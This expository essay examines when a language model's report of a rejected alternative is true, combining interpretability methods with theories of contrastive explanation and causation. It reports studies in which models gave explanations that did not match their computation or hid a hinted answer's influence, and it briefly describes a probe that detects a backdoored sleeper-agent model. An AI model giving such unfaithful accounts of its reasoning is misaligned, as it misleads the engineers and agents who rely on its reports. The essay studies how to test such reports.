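# What makes a model's report of rejected alternatives true

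## What these reports say and how a model's internals can be tested

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text. When it makes a choice, it often mentions options it did not take. Suppose a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, editing and running software) has to change a timeout for one service. It edits that service's own settings file and writes, "I considered editing the shared configuration file but rejected it because other services use it." A report of a rejected alternative is a statement like this, that the model considered an option and did not take it, with or without a reason. Whether the report is true depends on what happened inside the model, and researchers now have tools for examining part of that.

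The engineer who reads the sentence learns something that the edit does not reveal, because the same edit could come from an agent that considered the shared file and held back because of the other services, or from one that never considered it. A commit, the saved record of a change in the version-control system git, likewise contains nothing about the alternatives. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes that coding agents add lines beginning "Rejected:", such as one that turns down a background refresh on a timer because of a race condition (a bug that depends on which of two processes finishes first). Later agents would read these lines and skip the rejected options. If a line were false, they would skip an option that nobody had examined. *Lore* assumes that agents already hold the context of their decisions and need only write it down, but that assumption is in doubt.

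Models produce such reports much more often when asked. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave three open models 40 questions, each with several candidate answers and a short profile of every candidate. Answers included a rejection of a rival in 20.8% of items without prompting, and in 72.5% when the question asked for one. Accuracy was about 68% either way, so the request had no visible effect on how well the models chose. In one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ruled out a film "because the profile does not mention the director's death". About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile did contain the supposedly missing detail, an error anyone can catch by reading the input. The other complaints can still be false as accounts of the choice. For example, a profile may omit the director's death, but the model may have rejected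 the film for another reason.

### How a language model produces text

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

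Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, but only from earlier ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

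h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_{ℓ−1} is the stream before layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The activation at the top is therefore a sum of contributions, which lets researchers take one contribution out, or put in a different one, and watch the result.

After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The new token is added to the input, and the model runs again to produce the next one. With sampling, an alternative can be rejected purely by chance. If the shared file has a probability of 0.4 at the moment of choice and the service's own file has 0.6, the agent will edit the shared file in about four runs out of ten, with no difference inside the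 model before the draw.

### Reasoning before the choice and explanation after it

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, calls this text reasoning tokens and notes that they can come before and between the visible parts of a reply. If the reasoning includes the sentence about the shared file, that sentence is part of the input when the model picks the edit and can affect the choice.

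*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured how strongly such text can affect a choice. The researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning at various points, inserted the runner-up action into the text, and checked which action the model then ranked first. When the action the agent would eventually have taken had a probability below 0.7, the insertion changed which action ranked first every time. At probabilities of 0.95 and above, it did so in 62.5% of cases. Reasoning text can therefore be a cause of the action, though its effect is weaker when the model already gives one action a high probability.

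An explanation given afterwards cannot have influenced the choice. When the engineer asks why the agent left the shared file alone, the model starts a new series of runs, and the edit has already been made. Attention can still read the activations at earlier positions, including those where the model made its choice, as long as the same text is still in the input. Under the equation above, however, attention in layer ℓ reads the streams as they stood after layer ℓ−1, so the lower layers cannot later read anything that formed only near the top of the stack when the model chose.

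A model may also have to explain a choice without access to the reasoning in which it weighed the options. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the system carries over the input and output of each step but drops the reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude can build on reasoning from earlier turns when the developer's software sends it back. Users often cannot see the reasoning either, since Anthropic by default hides the thinking text of Claude 5 and later models and offers a summary on request. Someone who reads "I considered the shared file" in such a summary is reading a description of the reasoning, which is one step further from the computation than the reasoning itself.

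Engineers do rely on the reasoning messages of coding agents. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed 36 software engineers about these messages as a form of explanation. The engineers complained about length and technical detail, and felt that the agent was "talking to itself". These complaints concern readability. A reader cannot judge from the text whether the messages are accurate.

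### Tools for reading and changing activations

A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the space of possible vectors, that goes with a concept and affects behaviour connected with it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Before the model answered Austin, features for Texas became active, although the word Texas was not in the prompt.

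A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe one for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Its builders took dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a detector. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. A result like this shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

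To find out whether a model uses information it holds, researchers need to intervene by setting one variable from outside, leaving alone whatever does not depend on it, and seeing what changes. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation. For instance, researchers can remove a direction w from an activation h by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which leaves nothing along w. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues went a little further than removal and pushed features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give completions that were not capitals. A null result is harder to interpret because models often hold the same information in several places, so behaviour that survives an ablation may still depend on what the researchers removed.

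Steering changes a model's activations from h to h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α is the strength. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, gives an example from poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude had prepared "rabbit" as the last word of the next line before writing any of it. When the researchers subtracted the rabbit concept, the line ended in "habit". When they added the concept green, it ended in "green". But one added vector can shift several features at once, so a change in output does not by itself identify the mechanism.

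Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with Paris, and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with Rome. The researcher saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, puts it in the same layer of the Colosseum run, and reads the answer. If the model writes Paris, that one activation was enough to change the answer. If it still writes Rome, the relevant information was somewhere else, so researchers usually repeat the test across many layers and positions.

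### The addition case

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36+59. To follow the computation, they trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons, and traced how these features affected one another and the answer. They found two parallel paths. One produced an approximate sum, as features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other determined the last digit, as features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

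Interventions in the original model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, and when they suppressed the feature for the 9 in 59, it answered 91. Both answers kept the leading 9 but had the wrong last digit. The same last-digit feature was also active in different material, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to work out that the year was 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

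The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". This is the method taught in school, but the traced computation did not follow it. The researchers traced the 95 again within this longer conversation and found the same features, so the mismatch did not come from comparing two different calculations. They attributed it to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to do sums by a separate route, with no such text to imitate.

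The model's explanation is partly true, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced computation contains no carried one and no separate addition of the tens. The tracing is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw a small part of the mechanism. An untraced carrying step is still possible, but the two traced paths account for the answer and intervening on them changed it, so the burden of proof is on anyone who defends the model's explanation.

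An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to a human reader, and faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. Carrying the one is a highly plausible explanation of how a model added two numbers, since it is sound arithmetic and gives the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it is accurate and its steps are also correct reasoning. The second requirement is a problem for reports of rejected alternatives, because an agent might pass over the shared file for a silly reason, and a report that gave that reason would be true.

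Text written before the answer can fail in the same way as text written after it. Barez and colleagues collect experiments in which the prompt contained a hint such as "the answer is C". Models usually gave the hinted answer and wrote reasoning to support it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

A model's account of its own reasoning is sometimes faithful. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it had written down, but for the cosine of a large number, Anthropic found no sign of the calculation Claude described. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed a model through training on a decision task and compared its descriptions of itself with what it did. At an early checkpoint, the model's decisions already had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct ones, but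 its self-descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its behaviour. The second figure later rose to 0.83 without any explicit training in self-report. A model can evidently become good at a task before it can describe itself accurately, so good performance is weak evidence that its self-reports are accurate.

### Three questions about one sentence

The agent's activations may have represented editing the shared file as a possible action before it composed its remark, or the file may have come up only while it was composing the remark.

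The alternative may not have lost for the stated reason. The agent could have seriously considered editing the shared file but rejected it because the user's request named the other file, not because other services were involved. Testing this requires asking why the agent edited the file it did rather than the shared one, and then intervening, much as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed a model's leading diagnosis and the model produced a question suited to a rival illness instead.

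The report may not draw on any of this. Engineers often write warnings about shared configuration, and a model could produce the sentence from that pattern alone, as Haiku seems to have produced the school method. A sentence produced this way might still be true, but it would have been the same if the agent had rejected the shared file for another reason or had never considered it.

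## Splitting the report into claims: fact, foil and reason

The agent's remark about the shared file is a single sentence, but parts of it can be true while others are false. Philosophers have analyzed a closely related kind of statement, answers to questions of the form "why this rather than that?". Their work covers most of the remark, but not the word "considered", which adds a claim about what happened before the choice.

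### Explaining a contrast

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in Australia. Lipton's *Making a Difference* takes up Lewis's own example of why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The fact is what happened, going to Monash, and the foil is the specific alternative, going to Oxford. Lewis went partly because Monash had invited him and partly because he wanted to be where he had good friends. But he had good friends at Oxford too, so only the invitation explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

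*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained, here that Lewis went to Monash. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. Here it is going to Monash and going to Oxford, but another questioner might have in mind going to Monash and staying at home. The relevance relation determines what sort of answer the questioner wants, such as the events that led up to the trip or Lewis's motives for it. The question presupposes that the topic is true, that everything else in the contrast class is false, and that at least one relevant answer is true.

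An answer can meet these conditions and still be poor. Van Fraassen judges "because A" by how likely A is to be true, how far A favours the topic over its rivals, and how it compares with other possible answers. Favouring is relative, so A can favour the topic while making it less likely. If Monash and Oxford each start with a probability of 0.4, and news lowers Monash to 0.3 and Oxford to 0.01, the news favours Monash over Oxford even though it makes the trip to Monash less likely.

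One answer can also make another irrelevant. P screens off A from B when

Pr(B | P and A) = Pr(B | P)

so that anyone who already knows P learns nothing more about B from A. Suppose the user's request named the service's own settings file, and the agent always edits the file that a request names, whoever else uses the shared one. Then the request screens off the stated reason. The other services are real and the reason is a sensible one, but it tells us nothing further about why the agent made this edit.

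On van Fraassen's account, someone who says "because A" claims only that A is relevant, meaning that it is the sort of thing the questioner asked for. That is too weak for a report of a rejected alternative, because the other services' use of the shared file is the right sort of reason whether or not it influenced the agent.

Lipton's Difference Condition is stricter. It requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Monash's invitation was a cause of Lewis going to Monash, and there was no matching invitation from Oxford. Lewis had proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton tests that rule by supposing that both universities invited Lewis. The Monash invitation still satisfies the rule, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer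 explains why he chose Monash. A coding agent could make the same mistake by writing that it chose the service's own file because that file has a timeout setting, when the shared file has one too.

Lipton acknowledges that he has no principled account of which absent event counts as the counterpart. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton also does not settle what to say when there are several differences, some of which work against each other, although he thinks a single difference is rare in real life. The condition is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, whereas the agent made only one of the two edits. For such cases he suggests asking how the past would have differed if the foil had occurred, while holding fixed whatever fact and foil have in common. Unlike the events of 1979,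 a model can be rerun with one factor changed, which is why James Woodward's interventionist theory, in which a cause is something one could change in order to change the effect, suits models so well.

The cause needs a contrast too. Weber and De Bal quote the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's definition: "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are non-empty sets of contrast events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also describes two simpler proposals, one with a contrast only for the effect and one only for the cause. In Schaffer's form, Monash's inviting Lewis rather than not inviting him caused him to go to Monash rather than Oxford, but its inviting him by letter rather than by telephone presumably did not.

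The agent's stated reason, "because other services use it", leaves this contrast out. Suppose three other services use the shared file. The agent may have held back because there were three rather than none, in which case it would also have held back for one. Or it may have held back because there were three rather than one, in which case it would have accepted one. The stated reason fits both. A researcher testing the reason has to decide what to change the number to, because changing it to one could give a different result from changing it to none.

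### One situation or two

The computer scientist Tim Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. An alternative question, "why P rather than Q?", is about one situation in which P happened and Q did not. An example is "Why did Lewis go to Monash rather than to Oxford?" A congruent question, "why P here but Q there?", is about two situations, one in which P happened and one in which Q did. If a colleague had gone to Oxford that year, we could ask "Why did Lewis go to Monash when his colleague went to Oxford?", and the colleague's trip would have its own causes that someone could look up.

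Miller defines the answers with a structural causal model, a set of variables with rules that determine the values of some from the values of others. For Lewis, the variables might be whether Monash invites him, whether Oxford does, and where he goes, with a rule that he goes only where he is invited. The answer to an alternative question pairs a variable's actual value, which helped cause the fact, with a value that would have helped cause the foil in a hypothetical version of the situation. Here, the actual value could be that Oxford did not invite Lewis, and the hypothetical value that it did. For a congruent question, both values come from actual situations, in this case that Oxford invited the colleague and did not invite Lewis.

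A report of a rejected alternative answers an alternative question, about why the agent made one choice rather than another in the same run. The edit to the shared file is something the agent might have done in that run but didn't. Comparing that run with a different one answers a different question. Suppose the agent edited a shared file yesterday, in a project where no other service used it. The number of services using the file may well explain why the agent chose differently today. But the requests may also have been worded differently, or the agent may have read different files, and a difference between the two days need not be the reason the agent rejected the edit today.

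Such comparisons are still useful as evidence. Lipton regards the second case as a substitute for the experiment we would like to perform, which compares one case with itself as it would have been if the effect had not occurred. Historians and doctors usually have to rely on the substitute. With a language model, researchers can get much closer to that experiment by changing only the number of services and keeping the weights and the rest of the input the same.

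### A different foil needs a different reason

Suppose the engineer asks, "Why did you edit the service's own file?" If the foil is making no edit, the correct answer is that the user wanted a longer timeout. That doesn't explain why the agent chose this file over the shared one, because editing either would have given the user a longer timeout. If the foil is editing the shared file, the correct answer may be that other services use it. But that is a reason to leave the shared file alone, so it doesn't explain why the agent edited anything. If the engineer meant "rather than asking me first", neither answer explains why the agent didn't ask.

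A report can therefore be false even when the reason it gives was a real cause of the edit, if it attaches that reason to the wrong foil. Suppose the agent reports, "I rejected the shared file because you wanted a longer timeout." The user's wish for a longer timeout did lead the agent to make an edit, but it didn't affect which file the agent chose.

People rarely say which foil they have in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners infer it. They split 200 people into four groups and gave them 15 short stories. In one story, Sally opens a window, although turning on the air conditioning would have cooled the room better, and someone asks why she opened it. One group chose which of three possible contrasts the questioner meant. The other three groups never saw the why-question. One picked what could happen next, another picked the alternative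 closest to what had happened, and the third picked what could have happened instead.

The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). People seem to find the foil by looking back from the outcome. Before Sally acts, a reader might expect Frank, who wants cooler air, to do something. Once she has opened the window, the air conditioning becomes the obvious alternative.

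Besch and Gerstenberg then put the same questions to four language models, 50 times per story. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most popular human foil in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, which is the number expected from random guessing among three options. For every model except Qwen2.5-7B, the choices of foil correlated across stories with the model's own judgements about what could have happened instead, though more weakly than in people. In an analysis of individual choices, however, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's foils better than a uniform guess.

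These results probably understate what current models can do. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.2, and every model in the study had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The stories were also about people, so the study did not test whether a model picks the right foil when asked about its own action. But a better model would not remove the ambiguity, because the human participants often disagreed with one another too. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest stating the foil in the question. Stating it would also help anyone grading the answers, who might otherwise mark "you asked for a longer timeout" as false when it correctly answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

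Naming the foil has a drawback, though. An engineer who asks "why not the shared file?" supplies the alternative, and a model that never considered it can then come up with a reason against it. Besch and Gerstenberg raise a related possibility, that explainers prefer foils for which they have a coherent explanation. If models do this, an unprompted report may mention the alternative that was easiest to argue against, whether or not the model considered it.

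### What "considered" adds

An ordinary foil only has to be possible; nobody has to have thought of it. *Contrastive Causation* (2015), the slides for a talk on theories like Schaffer's, defines the cause and effect as actual events and their contrasts as "alternative possible events". If Oxford never crossed Lewis's mind in 1979, we can still ask why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford, and "Monash invited him and Oxford didn't" is still a good answer. But it would be false to say that he considered Oxford and rejected it because it hadn't invited him.

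"Considered and rejected" is a claim about history, true only if the foil figured in the process that led to the choice. That process need not resemble human deliberation. If the foil was absent from it, the true explanation of the contrast may refute the report. If the agent edited the service's own file because it had opened no other file, that is also why it did not edit the shared one. The other services played no part in the choice, though they might still be an excellent justification for it.

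The agent's sentence therefore makes four claims about what happened inside the model:

- The model represented editing the shared file as an option.
- That option competed, so that the agent could have ended up taking it.
- The option lost.
- The other services' use of the file made it lose.

Each claim on the list depends on the ones above it. An option can lose only if it competed, and it can compete only if the model represents it in some form. If one claim is false, so are all the claims below it, but a true claim does not guarantee that those below it are true.

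The opening claim is true only if the model represented changing the shared file as something it could do. While reading the project, it may well have represented the file as one that several services load, but that is not enough. Even if it did represent the change as an option, there may have been no chance of it choosing that option. A model can list three possible edits in its reasoning when it has already settled on one and included the other two because lists of options usually have more than one entry.

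Sampling can also happen to pick one competing option over another, with no reason behind the choice. The agent might then truthfully write that it considered editing the shared file and did not. But any reason it gave after "because" would be false, at least as an explanation of why it made one edit rather than the other on that occasion.

Searching the project will show whether other services use the shared file. If none do, the agent may still have described its choice accurately, since it may have held back because it wrongly believed they did. The same is true of the wrong complaints that Rastogi counted. A model that overlooked a detail in a film's profile may still have rejected the film because the detail seemed to be missing.

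### Ruled out or outranked

An option can be rejected because a defect rules it out or because another option ranks higher. Lewis might have rejected Oxford because it had not invited him. Or both universities might have invited him, and he might have found Oxford acceptable but liked Monash better. The difference shows when the chosen option becomes unavailable. If Monash withdrew its invitation, Lewis would stay at home in the first case but might go to Oxford in the second.

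The agent's stated reason could mean that it treats other services' use of a file as an absolute bar to changing it for the sake of one service, or only as a drawback that the service's own file doesn't have. If the service's own file were read-only, an agent with an absolute bar would stop or ask the user what to do. An agent that was only weighing drawbacks might edit the shared file, because that would now be the best option left.

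This matters to anyone who relies on the report later, such as an agent reading the "Rejected:" lines that Stetsenko proposes. If a defect ruled the option out, skipping it makes sense while the defect remains. If another option merely outranked it, an agent that keeps skipping it after the better option stops working will pass over the best choice available.

The two kinds of rejection also need different reasons. A defect can be a complete reason, as when a missing invitation rules out a visit. Outranking is a comparison, so the reason has to cover both options. "Other services use the shared file" counts in favour of the service's own file only if fewer services use that one, or if its use by others matters less. A model that describes a narrow preference as a defect names the right winner and loser, and perhaps the right factor, but misreports how the factor affected the choice. In Rastogi's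 film example, the missing detail about the director's death reads like a defect, but the model may have scored the film as acceptable and another candidate slightly higher.

### Whether contrasts reduce to ordinary causes

Some philosophers deny that contrastive explanation is a distinct kind of explanation. Dennis Temple and John Carroll treat "P rather than Q" as "P and not Q", so explaining it means explaining why P happened and why Q did not. David-Hillel Ruben proposed in 1987 that "P rather than Q" means that P happened and, roughly, that P's happening prevented Q. If they are right, foils are unnecessary, and an investigator could look only for the causes of the agent's edit and the causes of the shared file not being edited.

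Lipton argues against explaining a contrast by explaining the fact and then pointing out that it excluded the foil. Going to Monash excluded both going to Oxford and staying at home, so any explanation of the trip would have to work for both foils. But an explanation can work for only one of them. For example, Lewis's preference for Monash over Oxford could explain why he chose one over the other, but not why he travelled at all, since he might have liked his own study better than either.

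Christopher Hitchcock's analysis keeps the reduction by treating the question as why Lewis went to Monash, given that he went either to Monash or to Oxford. A preference between the two is then enough of an answer. This works, but only because the analysis puts the foil back in after "given that". The contrastive explanation becomes one part of a full causal explanation, and the foil determines which part.

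*Contrastive Causation* raises a different objection, that contrasts are redundant once the context of a causal claim is clear. That seems right for two engineers looking at the same pair of files. But reports of rejected alternatives often reach people, or other agents, who were not there when the model made the choice. Their only context is the report, so if it omits the foil, they have to guess it.

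The four claims do not depend on who wins this argument, because each is already an ordinary causal or historical claim about one process, and a reduction would not affect them. Ruben's analysis helps with the two kinds of rejection. Choosing the service's own file because it outranks the shared one prevents the edit to the shared file, but if a defect has already ruled the shared file out, the agent would have left it alone anyway, so its choice did not prevent that edit. Ruben later widened the analysis to allow relations other than prevention between the fact and the absence of the foil, so it can cover both kinds.

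## Stating the truth conditions as interventions

The agent's sentence about the shared file describes one run, but most of its content is about what would have happened in that run under other conditions. If the agent could have edited the shared file, some change to the run would have led it to do so. If the other services stopped it, removing them should have let it make the edit. Theories of causation specify which changes are fair tests of such claims and what must be held fixed during the test.

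### Interventions and equations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes several theories on which manipulating a cause "in the right way" changes its effect. Woodward's interventionist theory is one of them, and his *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains what "in the right way" requires. An intervention on X sets the value of X and overrides whatever normally determines it. It can affect Y only through X, and it must not coincide with another cause of Y. X is a cause of Y if at least one such intervention would change Y in at least some circumstances.

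A researcher might delete the other services from the project to test whether they stopped the agent from changing the shared file. If the deletion also removes the only text that mentions the file, the agent may leave the file alone because it no longer knows about it. The deletion then affects the choice in a second way, so it isn't an intervention on the number of services.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, write causal dependencies as structural equations. An equation such as X = Y + U works like an assignment in a program. It sets X from Y and U, and changing X does not change Y. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with X = x and keeping the others.

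The simplest test of a cause is the "but-for" test used in law, which counts C as a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example to show where it fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it caused the bottle to shatter.

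Halpern's solution is to add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. In the actual events Suzy's hits and Billy's doesn't. Now freeze "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, 0, and take away Suzy's throw. The bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. No similar freeze makes Billy's throw matter. The special circumstances in which one runs the test are a contingency. In general, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if both occurred and there are a different value x′ and a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that

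[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

which means that φ fails when X changes to x′ and W stays frozen at w. X must also contain nothing superfluous, or else dropping a match and sneezing would count as the cause of a fire. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition also allowed W to take values it did not actually have, under further restrictions.

These verdicts all depend on the causal model, meaning the choice of variables and equations, and two closely related models can give different verdicts on whether C caused E. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, since people can then argue about which model is better. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, add that the effects of interventions are in principle objective. A researcher chooses which variables to look for in a language model but doesn't decide what happens when they are changed.

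### A condition for each claim

None of these theories was written for reports of rejected alternatives, so the conditions below are a proposal based on them. A is the option the model chose, and B is the one it reports rejecting. The variables a and b are the model's internal states for A and B, and r is the factor the report gives as the reason.

- B was present before commitment if the model computed a state b that stood for doing B, and did so before its commitment point, after which its preferred option no longer changed.
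- B was live if removing the winner or the rejecting factor, with b held at its actual value, would have made the model choose B, and removing b as well would have undone this.
- B lost if it was live and the model had come to prefer A to B by the commitment point.
- B lost because of R if changing r to a stated alternative value, with b held at its actual value, would have made the model choose B rather than A.

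The condition for presence is deliberately weak. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets a stricter standard for representation: a state must carry information about something, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to be wrong. By that standard, a model does not represent an option for the purposes of the choice if no later part of the model reads it. Here, the condition for liveness covers use, so a researcher can report separately that an option was present and that it had no effect.

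The condition "B lost" is needed because an agent can fail to carry out the option the model preferred. Suppose the agent tried to edit the shared file, the system refused permission, and the agent then edited the other file and wrote that it had rejected the shared one. Editing the shared file was a live option and the agent did not carry it out, but the model had preferred it.

The last condition specifies an alternative value for r because the reason, like the choice, needs a contrast. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, uses Halpern and Pearl's equations to construct such contrasts. The condition is similar to Lipton's Difference Condition, since r has to account for the difference between the two options.

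### Three networks that make the same choice

A small constructed model shows why the conditions mention holding b fixed. Let A be editing the service's own file, B editing the shared file, and C asking the user, which is the default. Each option gets a score, and the highest score wins:

A = 2a  
B = b(3 − 2r)  
C = 0.5

In the actual run, a = 1 because the service's own file is available, and r = 1 because other services use the shared file. A therefore scores 2. If the model has thought of the shared file (b = 1), B scores 1, but B would score 3 if no other service used that file.

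The networks differ only in how they treat B. In network 1, b = 1 whatever a is. In network 2, b = 1 − a, because the network comes up with the shared file only when the service's own file is missing. In network 3, b = 1, but B gets a score of 0 whatever b is. All three choose A, and each could write, "I considered the shared file but rejected it because other services use it."

| Intervention | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
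|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A | A | A |
| Set b = 0 | A | A | A |
| Set r = 0 | B | A | A |
| Set a = 0 | B | B | C |
| Set a = 0, with b frozen at its actual value | B | C | C |

The report is true only of network 1. There, the shared file was present and would have won without the service's own file. It would also have won if no other service had used it. In network 2, b was 0 during the actual run, so even the claim that the shared file was considered is false. In network 3, the shared file was present but could not have won.

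Setting b = 0 deletes the rejected option but doesn't change the choice in any of the networks. Network 1 still chooses A because B was already losing, network 2 because there was nothing to delete, and network 3 because no score depends on b. Removing a rejected option normally leaves the choice unchanged, so a researcher who ablates it and sees the same choice has learned nothing about whether the report is true. Deleting the rejected option becomes informative once the winner has been deleted too. In network 1, setting a = 0 produces B, and setting b = 0 as well produces C.

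Removing the winner can also create a runner-up. Networks 1 and 2 both switch to B when a = 0, but B was a runner-up before the removal only in network 1. In network 2, B resembles Billy's rock, which would have hit the bottle only if Suzy's had not. Similarly, an engineer might make the service's own file read-only and ask the agent to try again. If the agent now edits the shared file, it may have had that option in reserve, or it may have thought of it only after the first one failed. Freezing b separates the two cases, because network 2 then can't fall back on the shared file and asks the user.

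Setting r = 0 without freezing b also distinguishes network 1 from the others, but only because r does not affect b in these networks. In a fourth network, the agent considers the shared file only when no other service uses it, so b = 1 − r. In the actual run, b = 0 and A wins. Setting r = 0 makes B appear with a score of 3 and win, as in network 1. The other services explain why the agent edited one file rather than the other, but it never considered the shared file, so a report that it rejected that file is false. If b stays frozen at 0 when r is set to 0, A still wins and the false report fails the test.

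Halpern discusses a story with the same structure as network 2. An assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote. The target survives, but most people would deny that the antidote was the cause, since there was no poison for it to neutralize. In network 2, the other services are like the antidote. They would have been a good reason not to edit the shared file if the model had thought of doing so.

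### Rejection by inhibition

In network 1, the stated reason lowers B's score but leaves it above the default. A reason can also reduce an option's score to 0, as when a defect rules it out. To model this, let B = b(3 − 3r), with b = 1. B now scores 0 in the actual run, and setting a = 0 produces C with or without the freeze, just as in network 3. Setting r = 0 distinguishes the two networks, since B rises to 3 and wins here but stays at 0 in network 3. The condition for liveness therefore allows the researcher to remove either the winner or the rejecting factor, because removing only the winner would make the most strongly rejected options look as if they had never been live.

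Inhibition can act on the state instead of the score. Suppose the model first forms an early state b₁ = 1 for the shared file, and the other services then switch it off, leaving a later state b₂ = b₁(1 − r), and B scores 3b₂. The model has considered the shared file and rejected it for the stated reason, but a researcher who finds only b₂ will see 0. If they freeze b₂ at 0 and set r = 0, A still wins, and the true report appears false. Freezing b₁ at 1 gives the right result, because b₂ returns to 1 when r is set to 0, and B wins.

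The later state looks the same as in the fourth network, where b = 1 − r and the shared file never arose as an option. Only the earlier state distinguishes an option that the model suppressed from one that never arose, so the intervention should freeze the state before the reason has acted on it. *Causality & Control Flow* (2019) describes a related problem: Halpern's definition can give unintuitive causes when the frozen variables carry data rather than determine which path a process takes.

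### Two reasons at once

An agent can have more than one sufficient reason. Let s = 1 mean that the user asked for the service's own file by name, and let B = b(3 − 2·max(r, s)). When r = s = 1, B scores 1. Removing either reason leaves the score at 1 because the other still applies, but removing both raises it to 3. Neither reason passes a but-for test, yet it would be odd to conclude that the agent rejected the shared file for no reason.

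Halpern and Pearl treat a similar case, in which two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest and either match would burn it down. Under their earlier definition, each match is a cause, because one may test it by supposing that the other was never dropped. Under Halpern's later definition, one may not suppose this, because the other match was in fact dropped. The two matches together are then the cause, and each is part of it. The later definition is better here because it distinguishes this forest from one that burns only if both arsonists drop a match. A report that the agent rejected the shared file because other services use it seems true if their use of it was part of the cause. If the agent writes "only because", or adds that it would otherwise have edited the shared file, the report is false.

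Sometimes only one of two sufficient reasons produces the choice. The model might check whether other services use the file and look at the wording of the request only if none do. The second reason then has its own internal state, s′ = s(1 − r), and B = b(3 − 2·max(r, s′)). In the actual run s′ = 0. If the researcher sets r = 0, s′ becomes 1 and the model still chooses A. If the researcher also holds s′ at 0, the model chooses B, so the reason was the other services' use of the file, not the wording of the request. Changing r or s in the prompt could not show this, because the model's choices would be the same as in the network where both reasons count.

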